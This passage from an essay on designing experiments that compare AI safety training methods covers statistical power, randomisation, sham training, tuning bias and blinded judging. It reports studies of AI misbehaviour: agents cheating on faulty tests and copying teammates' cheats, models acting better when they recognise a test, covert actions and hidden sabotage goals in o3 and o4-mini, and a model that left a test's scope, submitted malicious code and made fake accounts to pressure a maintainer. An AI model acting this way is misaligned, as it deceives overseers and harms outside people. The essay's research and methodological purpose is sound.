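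Those answers are less precise than they look, because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for σ. Detecting a 6.3-point effect would take three runs per arm at the lower end and more than 400 at the upper end. If ten runs had given the same standard deviation, the interval would have been about 3 to 8 points, and the required number of runs would have been between 5 and 35 per arm. Knopov and Shvai simulated experiments that estimate σ from a pilot and use that estimate to choose the number of runs. Many of these experiments had too few runs. This happened much less often when the formula used a cautious upper limit for σ instead of the pilot's estimate.

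Using σ from somebody else's experiment is also risky. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examines how unequally speech models treat different groups of speakers. Detecting the same difference on one measure of inequality with 80% power would take three runs per arm for gender, five for ethnicity and 94 for accent. The paper describes 94 as "more than anyone will train", though all three estimates are rough because each comes from six runs.

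### Twelve runs, spent two ways

A laboratory that can afford twelve post-training runs could copy Lind and try six methods with two runs each, or it could test one method against a control, with six runs in each arm. If σ is 4.4 points, then by the formula the first design can detect a difference of about 14 points between any two arms with 90% power, and the second can detect a difference of about 8 points.

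Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula treats σ as known. In practice the laboratory estimates σ from the same few runs, which sometimes happen to lie close together and make the noise look small. The t-test allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares language model designs using three seeds each, and uses a multiplier of 4.30 for the margin of error around each average. With that multiplier, the result for the three Greek scores changes from 73.8 ± 5.0 to 73.8 ± 10.9.

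The table shows the same correction applied to a comparison of two arms. Its last column gives the smallest p-value that a two-sided permutation test can produce.

| Runs per arm | Detectable effect by the formula | Detectable effect with a t-test | Smallest permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 points | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 3 | 12 points | 16 points | 0.10 |
| 4 | 10 points | 12 points | 0.03 |
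| 6 | 8 points | 9 points | 0.002 |
| 12 | 6 points | 6 points | below 0.000001 |

If six arms of two runs each are about equally noisy, the laboratory can estimate the noise from all of them together, which lowers the smallest detectable effect from 30 points to about 17. But six arms form 15 pairs. If σ is known and none of the methods has any effect, the probability that at least one pair passes the usual 5% test is about 37%. A stricter threshold would lower this probability but raise the smallest detectable effect.

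So two arms of six look much better, but only if the laboratory has picked a method that works. If Lind had tested only vinegar against sea water, with six men on each, he would have learned nothing useful about curing scurvy. Six small arms make sense if the laboratory expects one method to be far better than the rest but does not know which. If it expects all the methods to change the result by 5 or 10 points, the six-arm design will mostly rank them by luck.

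### Three runs against three

Researchers often train three models per arm, which is too few for a two-sided permutation test to reach significance at the 5% threshold, whatever the results. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. In two of these, one for each direction, every result in one arm is higher than every result in the other. These are the most extreme splits, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

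Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. Their language model fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. They trained it in two ways, with three seeds each, and measured what share of faulty programs each model could repair in one round. Models trained with the standard method repaired 13.9% with every seed, while those trained with the new method repaired 18.3%, 18.9% and 19.4%. The gap between the averages is about 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, yet a version of the permutation test that uses only the order of the results gave a p-value of exactly 0.10. They also ran a t-test, which gave 0.004.

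The two tests disagree because the permutation test ignores how wide the gap is. The t-test uses the width, but it assumes that results within each arm follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that. Here the gap is so wide that the new method is very probably better. The assumption is more doubtful for the Greek models, where two runs scored about 76 and one fell to 69. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their training occasionally fails, in which case three good runs might only mean that a failure hasn't happened yet. One more run per arm would have let the permutation test reach a p-value of 0.03.

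### Showing that a method makes no difference

Laboratories often also want to show that a safety method does no damage, for example that honesty training doesn't make a model worse at mathematics. A non-significant difference does not show this, because a small experiment will usually miss a real loss.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos title one section "Data selection does nothing". Training on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on 15,607 chosen at random gave 69.0. If each score comes from one run, and those runs vary as much as the three seeds did, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. Careful selection could then raise the score by 10 points or lower it by 10, so noise undermines this negative finding as well as their positive ones.

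Knopov and Shvai describe a better test. The laboratory decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and calls two methods equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually a 90% interval) lies within that margin. Knopov and Shvai applied the test to two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar pictures. With two runs each, the methods had scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin was 0.01, but the test did not show that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai calculated that it had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that raising this to 80% would have required twelve runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal.

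### Answering several questions with the same runs

Lind could have separated the effects of oranges and lemons by giving three of his twelve men oranges, three lemons, three both and three neither. He could then have judged each fruit by comparing the six men who ate it with the six who did not, using all twelve men in both comparisons. This is a factorial design, in which the experimenter tries every combination of two or more treatments. Fisher argued for such designs in his 1926 essay, against the common advice to ask one question at a time.

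In an invented example, a laboratory tests two methods for reducing lies, the honesty dialogues and a reward for admitting awkward facts. The laboratory does three runs of each combination of the methods, and the table gives the average share of test conversations in which the models lied.

| | No reward for admissions | Reward for admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogues | 25% | 19% |
| Honesty dialogues | 15% | 13% |

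The honesty dialogues reduce lying by 10 points without the reward and by 6 points with it, or 8 points on average. The reward reduces lying by 6 points with ordinary dialogues and by 2 points with honesty dialogues, or 4 points on average. Each average compares six runs with the other six, so it is as precise as if the laboratory had used all twelve runs to test that method alone. Two separate experiments of the same precision would need 24 runs, or 18 if they shared a control arm.

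The design also shows whether the methods interfere with each other, though much less precisely. In the example, the dialogues' effect is 4 points smaller when the laboratory also uses the reward. That figure depends on all four averages of three runs, so its standard error is twice that of the average effects. With σ at 4.4 points, the laboratory could detect an interaction of about 16 points, so the 4 points could easily be due to chance. Interactions matter when the laboratory decides which methods to use. If the dialogues worked well alone but added nothing to the reward, their average effect would understate what they do alone and overstate what they add to the reward.

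Chang and colleagues used a small factorial design to test which part of a pretraining seed makes models differ, the starting parameters or the order of the data. They already had two base models that differed in both, so they trained two more, each with the starting parameters of one original and the data order of the other. After post-training, pairs of models that shared only the starting parameters had an average correlation of 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order. Pairs that shared neither had an average of 0.823. Neither part had a detectable effect on its own, and testing both took only two extra pretraining runs. With only four base models, though, the experiment could have missed an effect that differs from one run to another.

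Researchers can sometimes get part of this benefit from runs they already have. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 models while trying out different data. Six learned only from worked reasoning, and nine went through a second phase that added ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008. But the two groups had not used the same versions of the training data in equal numbers. When they compared models only within the same version, there were 16 ways to arrange the results, and the real one was the second most extreme, for a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. If they had planned 16 runs, with two runs of each recipe on each of four versions, there would have been 6 arrangements within each version and 6⁴ = 1,296 in total.

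## Can training variants be assigned at random, and what confounding remains?

Copies of a checkpoint are identical, so it doesn't matter which copy gets the honesty dialogues and which gets the ordinary ones. Each training run also has a seed, a machine, a start date and usually an engineer who watches over it, and any of these can differ between the arms. A laboratory can list its planned runs as slots, each with its own base model, seed, machine and start date, and assign each slot to an arm at random. This is easier than randomising patients, but some differences between the arms remain even with random assignment.

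### How to assign the runs

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare the honesty dialogues with the ordinary ones and can afford four runs on each of three base models. It could proceed as follows.

1. Before training anything, write down the base models, the arms, the number of runs and the main measure, and draw the seeds with a random number generator.
2. Tune each arm's settings with the same number of trial runs, using seeds and test prompts that will not appear in the comparison. Then freeze the settings.
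3. Give each of the twelve runs a slot with a base model, a seed, a machine and a start date.
4. Within each base model, draw lots to give two slots to each arm.
5. Fix the number of training steps and the checkpoint to test, and keep to both however the runs look along the way.
6. Analyse every run that started, in the arm to which the lots assigned it.

There are 6 ways to divide four slots equally between two arms, so three base models with four slots each allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 assignments. A two-sided permutation test can then give a p-value as low as 2/216, or 0.9%. Each base model is a block, so its general level of lying cancels out when the arms are compared.

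Writing the plan down stops a laboratory from changing it later without anyone noticing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this for 17 experiments on AI agents, which are models that use tools and act with little human direction. Before each experiment, Vaid stored a protocol that fixed the design, the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and the expected range of each result. Vaid dated and explained any later amendment. These experiments varied what finished models saw and involved no training, but a laboratory could write the same kind of protocol for training runs.

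Choosing seeds after seeing results breaks allocation concealment, which Hill protected by sealing his envelopes. An engineer who knows from a pilot that seed 4 produced a bad model can assign seed 4 to the control arm. This biases the comparison only if a seed that did badly in the pilot also tends to do badly in the real runs, which may not be the case when the training data differ.

Choosing among the real runs is worse, because the engineer can see the results instead of having to predict them. Suppose the honesty dialogues do nothing, and the rate of lying varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the laboratory trains with five seeds and reports the best run, that model's rate of lying will on average be 3.5 points lower than a typical one's.

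### Do identical copies need randomisation at all?

There is a serious case that experiments run on computers don't need randomisation. Engineers have long experimented on programs that simulate, for example, the flow of air over a wing. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that many such programs give identical results when rerun with the same inputs. *Generative Models* (2022) credits them with the conclusion that such experiments rarely need blocking or randomisation, because the experimenter knows in detail how the program produces its results. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) gives the similar reason that computer experiments have no outside influences to control.

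Random seeds alone do not defeat this argument. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* also covers programs with built-in randomness, and concludes that experimenters need to repeat runs, not that they need to draw lots. This is right for the copies and the seeds. If nobody has used the seeds before, giving numbers 1 to 6 to one arm and 7 to 12 to the other is as fair as drawing lots, since nobody can know which seeds will give better results.

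Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, think the experimenter has to introduce randomness to calculate a margin of error, even for a program that has none. One of the two approaches they describe is to choose the program's inputs partly at random. Using new random seeds in training serves a similar purpose.

The argument fails because a laboratory does not control everything that affects a training run. Chang and colleagues could not reproduce their own pretraining run from the same seed, and laboratories also replace machines and update software during experiments. The statistician George Box described the same problem in factories, where machine parts wear out and operators forget things, so any process drifts if nobody corrects it. In *Must We Randomize Our Experiment?*, Box (1989) suggests asking whether two measurements taken a hundred steps apart would differ more, on average,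 than two taken one after the other. If they would, it is unsafe to finish all the runs of one treatment before starting the next.

Suppose a laboratory does twelve training runs on one base model, six with honesty dialogues and six as controls, and a software update halfway through makes every later model lie 3 points less. If the control runs all came first, the dialogues will seem to reduce lying by 3 points even if they do nothing. If the laboratory randomises the order of all twelve runs, the update is equally likely to favour either arm and typically causes an error of about 0.9 points. If it does the runs in pairs, one from each arm in random order, an update between two pairs causes no error.

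Engineers also intervene in training, for example by restarting a run from an earlier checkpoint or changing a setting when it starts to go wrong. An engineer who believes in the honesty dialogues may take more trouble over the runs that use them. Drawing lots prevents the most skilled engineer from looking after only one arm, but an engineer who works on several arms can still treat them differently. *Theory and Practice of Algorithm Engineering* (2021) recommends that the same developer write both of the algorithms in a comparison, which removes differences in skill but not in enthusiasm. Automation helps with some of this, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it does not remove bias in how people configure the equipment, define the outcome or analyse the results.

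Box advises randomising whenever it complicates the experiment only slightly. If randomising is nearly impossible, he would run the experiment without it only if the process is stable, and otherwise not run it at all. Shuffling a queue of short post-training runs takes a few lines of code, so his first rule applies to most comparisons of safety methods. A pretraining run that occupies a whole computing cluster for months is harder to reschedule, and the laboratory then has to judge honestly how much has changed between runs.

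### The treatment is usually a bundle

Random assignment shows whether a treatment made a difference, but not which part of it was responsible. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only a program written to cheat could pass it. Their instructions forbade cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

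Team agents cheated more than single agents, mostly because their instructions included an extra sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Vaid tested the effect of this sentence separately. Single agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

Safety training changes many more things at once. If a laboratory adds 10,000 honesty dialogues to its usual training, it also makes the training longer, changes the average length of the examples, and teaches the model the style of whoever wrote the dialogues. The model may then lie less because it has learned to give shorter answers, which leave less room for a false claim.

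Sham training controls for the amount and form of training by matching the real intervention in both while leaving out its supposed active part, as a placebo pill leaves out the drug. The ordinary dialogues can serve as the sham for the honesty dialogues if they also match them in topic and author. The laboratory must first decide what it thinks the active part is. If the honesty dialogues work because the assistant in them is always truthful, and the assistant in the ordinary dialogues is too, then the sham also contains the active part and the comparison will understate the effect.

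Sham training can itself make a model less safe, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as it did in experiments by Fraser and colleagues. Suppose an untouched model carries out 5% of unsafe instructions, a sham-trained model 20% and a safety-trained model 8%. The safety training did harm compared with leaving the model untouched, but the comparison with the sham shows that it prevented most of the damage that extra training causes. A developer who will fine-tune the model anyway needs the comparison with the sham, while one who could leave the model as it is needs the comparison with the untouched model.

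### When random rewards raise the score

The best-known demonstration of why sham training matters comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each of the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. They then replaced the reward with worse and worse substitutes and kept everything else the same. The table gives the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

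| What the training rewarded | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 points |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the full gain, even though they carry no information about which answers are right. The information in the correct rewards accounts for only the other 7.7 points. A laboratory that compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have attributed the whole gain to that information, which is nearly four times its actual effect.

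Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing computer code that it cannot run. Its answers are right 60.9% of the time when it does this and 28.0% when it doesn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the model. Random rewards should strengthen and weaken any habit by roughly the same amount, but in their account clipping upsets this balance in favour of habits the model already has.

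*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination, since Qwen had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the evidence that Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on fresh problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. If most of a model's answers are already right, random rewards will reinforce few wrong ones.

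Neither of these replies fully explains the results that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They also trained an earlier and a later checkpoint of one OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on answers written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points on average, respectively. Something about the starting model therefore matters besides the answers it produces.

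In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run ever scored above 23% when they removed the instruction as well. This second layer of sham training suggests that the instruction can matter even when there is no problem to solve.

A laboratory can use random rewards as a control without settling this dispute, because whatever produces the gain should work in both arms and cancel out when they are compared. Both arms have to start from the same model, since Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did little for OLMo and Llama models and made some of them worse. The control also needs several runs because the effects of random rewards vary so much.

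Kirouane and Petrocheilos used such a control, with random rewards, for the reinforcement-learning stage of their Greek models, following a plan they had registered beforehand. Training with real rewards reduced the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, and training with random rewards did not. In the invented example of a reward for admitting awkward facts, the sham arm would give out the same number of rewards at random. If the model then lied less in both arms, the laboratory would know that the real reward was not teaching the model to admit such facts.

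### When one arm gets more tuning

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, which determines how much each step changes the parameters. People who invent a method usually spend weeks finding good settings for it, then compare it with a standard method that uses settings copied from an old paper.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how much tuning matters when comparing optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Many papers had claimed that a new optimiser was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one, meaning that AdamW needed 1.4 to 2 times as much training text to predict text equally well. Several of those papers had used AdamW with settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. On a small model, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing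 only the learning rate in that recipe, so better tuning of the control arm could produce a gain as large as those claimed for new optimisers.

They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally thoroughly, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. Tuning does not explain the whole difference between 2 and 1.1, because the rivals' advantage also shrank as the models grew.

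Using identical settings in both arms is unfair. For example, weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large, works best at about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. It is fairer to tune each arm with the same number of trial runs and use the best settings found for each. Even then, the ranking depends on the conditions. A study by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, ranked some of the same optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to that study's smaller batches of text per training step, and partly to differences in tuning.

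Tuning one arm more than the other creates two errors, and retraining with new seeds removes only one of them. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 settings for the honesty dialogues and one for the ordinary dialogues. If the settings make no difference and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points better than average by luck. Retraining with new seeds exposes that luck. But if some settings are better than others, the tuned arm will keep its advantage with new seeds, and the laboratory will wrongly attribute that advantage to the honesty dialogues.

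An untrained model can also be a weak baseline if the prompt does not suit it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's official chat format substantially lowers the base model's scores, so its starting accuracy is probably an underestimate. Some of its gain from training, with real or random rewards, may come from overcoming the unsuitable format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, against official figures. They argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one whose prompt includes a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

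### Dropped runs and favourite checkpoints

Leaving out failed training runs can make a recipe look better and more consistent. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept all three of the Greek runs that differed only in their seeds. If they had dismissed the worst one as a failure, the average would have risen from 73.8 to 76.3 and the standard deviation would have fallen from 4.4 to 0.14.

If a method ruins one run in three, those failures are an effect of the method, and a developer who adopts it will face them too. The laboratory should therefore analyse every run it started, just as physicians usually count patients in the arm to which they were assigned even if they stop taking the drug. If a power cut ruins a run, the laboratory can repeat it with the same seed and in the same arm, because the fault has nothing to do with the method. But it must have decided beforehand which faults justify a repeat,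 and nobody may look at the score first.

Picking the best run causes a larger error when results vary widely. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% and its best run finished at 80%, but the average of all 16 runs was 18%. Mao and colleagues report both figures because they wanted to know what training can achieve as well as what it usually does. A laboratory comparing safety methods needs the average, though a developer who trains 16 models to release one might reasonably want the best. The developer would have to choose that model on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

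The choice of checkpoint within a run can also bias the comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that two optimisers can swap ranks several times as it falls. Someone who compared them at an intermediate checkpoint could therefore pick the wrong winner. Choosing the best-looking checkpoint from each run, or stopping a run as soon as it looks good, also favours the arm whose results fluctuate more, because it is more likely to produce a high score by chance. Fixing the checkpoint in advance avoids both problems.

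### When one arm affects another

Separate copies of a model do not share parameters, but the arms can still interfere with each other through the text the copies produce.

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is more likely to choose a cat.

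This could easily happen by accident in a safety comparison. Suppose a laboratory has already trained an honest model and uses it to write the ordinary dialogues for the control arm. Some of that model's honesty may pass into the control models, which would make the honesty dialogues look less effective. Removing every mention of honesty from the ordinary dialogues might not prevent this. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits can also pass through computer code and written reasoning.

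Starting both arms from the same base model makes a comparison more precise but also makes this leak more likely. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

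Tang and colleagues took care to give their control students sham training. In the first set of experiments, the control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. In the second set, students learned from the probabilities that a teacher gave to each possible next word. The control students' placebo teacher had trained on documents that did not mention animals.

The leak is sometimes weak or absent. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One group of student models named wolves in 50% of their answers when the prompt opened with the same words as in training, but in only 13% without those words, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues, however, did find a leak after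 training all the parameters of a small Pythia model. Leaks are therefore hard to predict, but researchers can easily prevent them by never training one arm on text from another.

Interference can also happen after training, when agents work together. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat that the system accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rates of copying varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 attempts.

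If a laboratory put honesty-trained and control agents in the same team, the control agents' cheats could spread to the honesty-trained agents. The honest agents could also improve the control agents. In one experiment, a single warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Both effects make the arms look more alike than they would if the agents worked separately. The laboratory should therefore assign whole teams to each arm and count each team as one unit. This design needs many agents to produce even a few units. Vaid's network experiment involved 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks made of close-knit groups, but Vaid warns that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

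One test question can affect the next in a similar way. When the conversation continued, agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An evaluator can avoid most of this effect by starting a new conversation for every question.

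A laboratory can assign training variants at random, and for short post-training runs it has little reason not to. Random assignment keeps seeds, machines, dates and staff from systematically favouring either arm. But the laboratory still decides what goes into the sham training, how much tuning each arm gets and which failures count, and these decisions can easily change the result by more than the safety method does.

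## How can the results be judged without favouring one arm?

After training, someone has to decide which answers count as lies or refusals. Lind judged his patients' recovery himself, knowing what each man had taken. Researchers comparing models can blind the judges to which training method produced each answer, though blinding the models is much harder.

### Hiding the arm from the judge

A laboratory can easily hide from human judges which arm produced each answer by removing the models' names and shuffling the answers from all the arms together. However, the answers themselves may still reveal the arm. If Lind had asked a second surgeon to examine the twelve men without telling him who had taken what, the surgeon might have identified the two on the medicinal paste by the garlic on their breath. A model that has learned to quote a safety rule before it refuses is just as easy to identify.

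Most laboratories use another model as the judge because there are too many answers for people to read. In the study of 150 models trained to refuse, Chang and colleagues collected nearly ten million answers to harmful requests and used a language model named WildGuard to label each one as a refusal or not. An automatic judge does not favour a theory and needs no information about the arms, but it makes mistakes.

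WildGuard often labelled refusals as failures to refuse. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard had caught about 98% of the real failures, but only 53% of the answers it labelled as failures were real ones. It had put the average failure rate of the 150 models at 52.8%, which the audit adjusted to 27.8% (95% interval 23.0% to 32.4%). The 25-point difference implies that WildGuard mislabelled about 35% of all refusals, since refusals made up 72.2% of answers after the adjustment.

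People also disagree about what a refusal is. In a separate exercise, the same two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models, each working alone and blind to the model, the judge and the other's labels. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher in the audit of 400 answers, at 0.768. But in 28 cases there, one researcher saw a refusal and the other saw harmless compliance, and in 27 of them the researcher who had registered the study's predictions was the one who saw a refusal. Blinding stops a judge from applying a habit like this to one arm more than the other, though it doesn't remove the habit.

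The 1,200 answers were a check on the study's main result, that models built on the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same requests. Such models write almost identical answers, so WildGuard could have made the same mistake on both and made them look more alike than they were. By its labels, the correlation between these models was 0.203 higher than the correlation between models from separate runs. By the hand labels it was 0.156 higher. The result survived, although the judge may have exaggerated it. (The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain.)

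### When the judge errs more in one arm

A judge that makes more mistakes in one arm than in the other can create a difference where there is none. A judge that misses 35% of refusals in both arms makes a real difference look about a third smaller, but does not create a false one.

Suppose a safety method changes only how a model words its refusals, so the control and trained models both fail to refuse 27.8% of requests. The control models tend to refuse by steering the user towards something harmless, while the trained models say plainly that they won't help. If the judge recognises the plain refusals more often, it will count more failures in the control arm.

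| | Control arm | Trained arm |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures to refuse | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Share of refusals that the judge misses | 35% | 20% |
| Refusals counted as failures | 25.3% | 14.4% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 53.1% | 42.2% |

The laboratory would report that its method cut failures by 11 points, although the models are as likely as before to help with a harmful request. Random assignment and extra training runs do not prevent this error, because every run in the trained arm has learned the new wording.

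The laboratory can correct for this by having people label a random sample from each arm, blind, and adjusting each arm's rate separately. Chang and colleagues corrected their rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of reported failures that are real. In the example, the precision is 52% in the control arm and 66% in the trained arm. Multiplying each arm's rate by its own precision brings both back to 27.8%. Using a single precision of about 58% for both arms would leave a false gain of 6 points.

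Correcting each arm separately takes many labels. Even with 200 reported failures labelled from each arm, the labelling alone gives the corrected difference a standard error of about 2.3 points. Chang and colleagues tested whether WildGuard's precision varied among their 25 collections of pretraining text and found no sign that it did (p = 0.32). But they had only about 16 labelled answers per collection, and their estimates of precision ranged from 1% to 89%. They caution that the test result is not evidence that WildGuard errs equally often on all the collections.

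A second automatic judge can show people which answers most need reading. WildGuard was right more than 90% of the time when it agreed with another judge, Qwen3Guard, but only about 40% of the time when they disagreed. Chang and colleagues therefore took 40% of their first hand-labelled sample from the disagreements, then weighted the results so these hard cases did not count for too much.

### When the model recognises the test

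A patient who knows that he is getting the real drug may feel better because of it. The closest problem for a model is that it may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. If this happens equally often in both arms, the test will make both look safer than they are. If the safety method changes how often it happens, the comparison itself is biased:

measured rate = r × (rate when the model recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

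Suppose a model lies in 2% of conversations that it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. If training raises the share it recognises as tests from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of lying falls from 18.2% to 9.2%. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the model will lie as often as before.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden bad behaviour, ran into this problem in 2025 when they tried to train models not to scheme. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short list of rules and reason about it before acting (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it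 cannot keep to the rules.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports how often the models it tested took covert actions across more than 180 situations. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The paper also reports how often the models mentioned being tested in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting.

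| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but the models also mentioned tests more often, and recognising a test can change what a model does. In one scenario, the researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript in which it had deliberately underperformed, and told it that it would not be deployed if anyone found out. o3 sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test.

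The researchers also edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they added such thoughts. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers decided which reasoning contained the thought. It does not show how much of the thirtyfold fall came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

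The table gives a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement could be due to models recognising a test and saying so. If the trained o3 would otherwise have taken a covert action every time it mentioned a test, that would explain at most 4.5 points of its 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 points out of 8.4. Stated recognition therefore cannot explain the whole improvement in either model. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and these figures don't limit how much of the improvement that could explain.

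Recognition of tests also rose without safety training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from a separate OpenAI run that trained only capabilities, and found that mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. An arm that gets more reinforcement learning of any kind may therefore become better at spotting tests, which is another reason to give the control arm sham training.

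On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the anti-scheming training reduced deception much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. This would be expected if the models were partly responding to the artificial look of the other tests. But the chat test also covers different behaviour, such as falsely saying that a user's code has been fixed, and the rules may work less well on that. OpenAI warns against directly comparing the results of the two measures and does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

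Apollo Research also describes a test in which the researchers knew the model's hidden goal because they had trained it in themselves. They first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor and then gave it the anti-scheming training. The sabotage largely stopped, but when they tried harder to provoke it, the model still broke the rules in some cases to pursue the hidden goal. So the training had suppressed the goal in that model without fully removing it.

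### Newer Claude models attacked less

The same uncertainty affects a more serious case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

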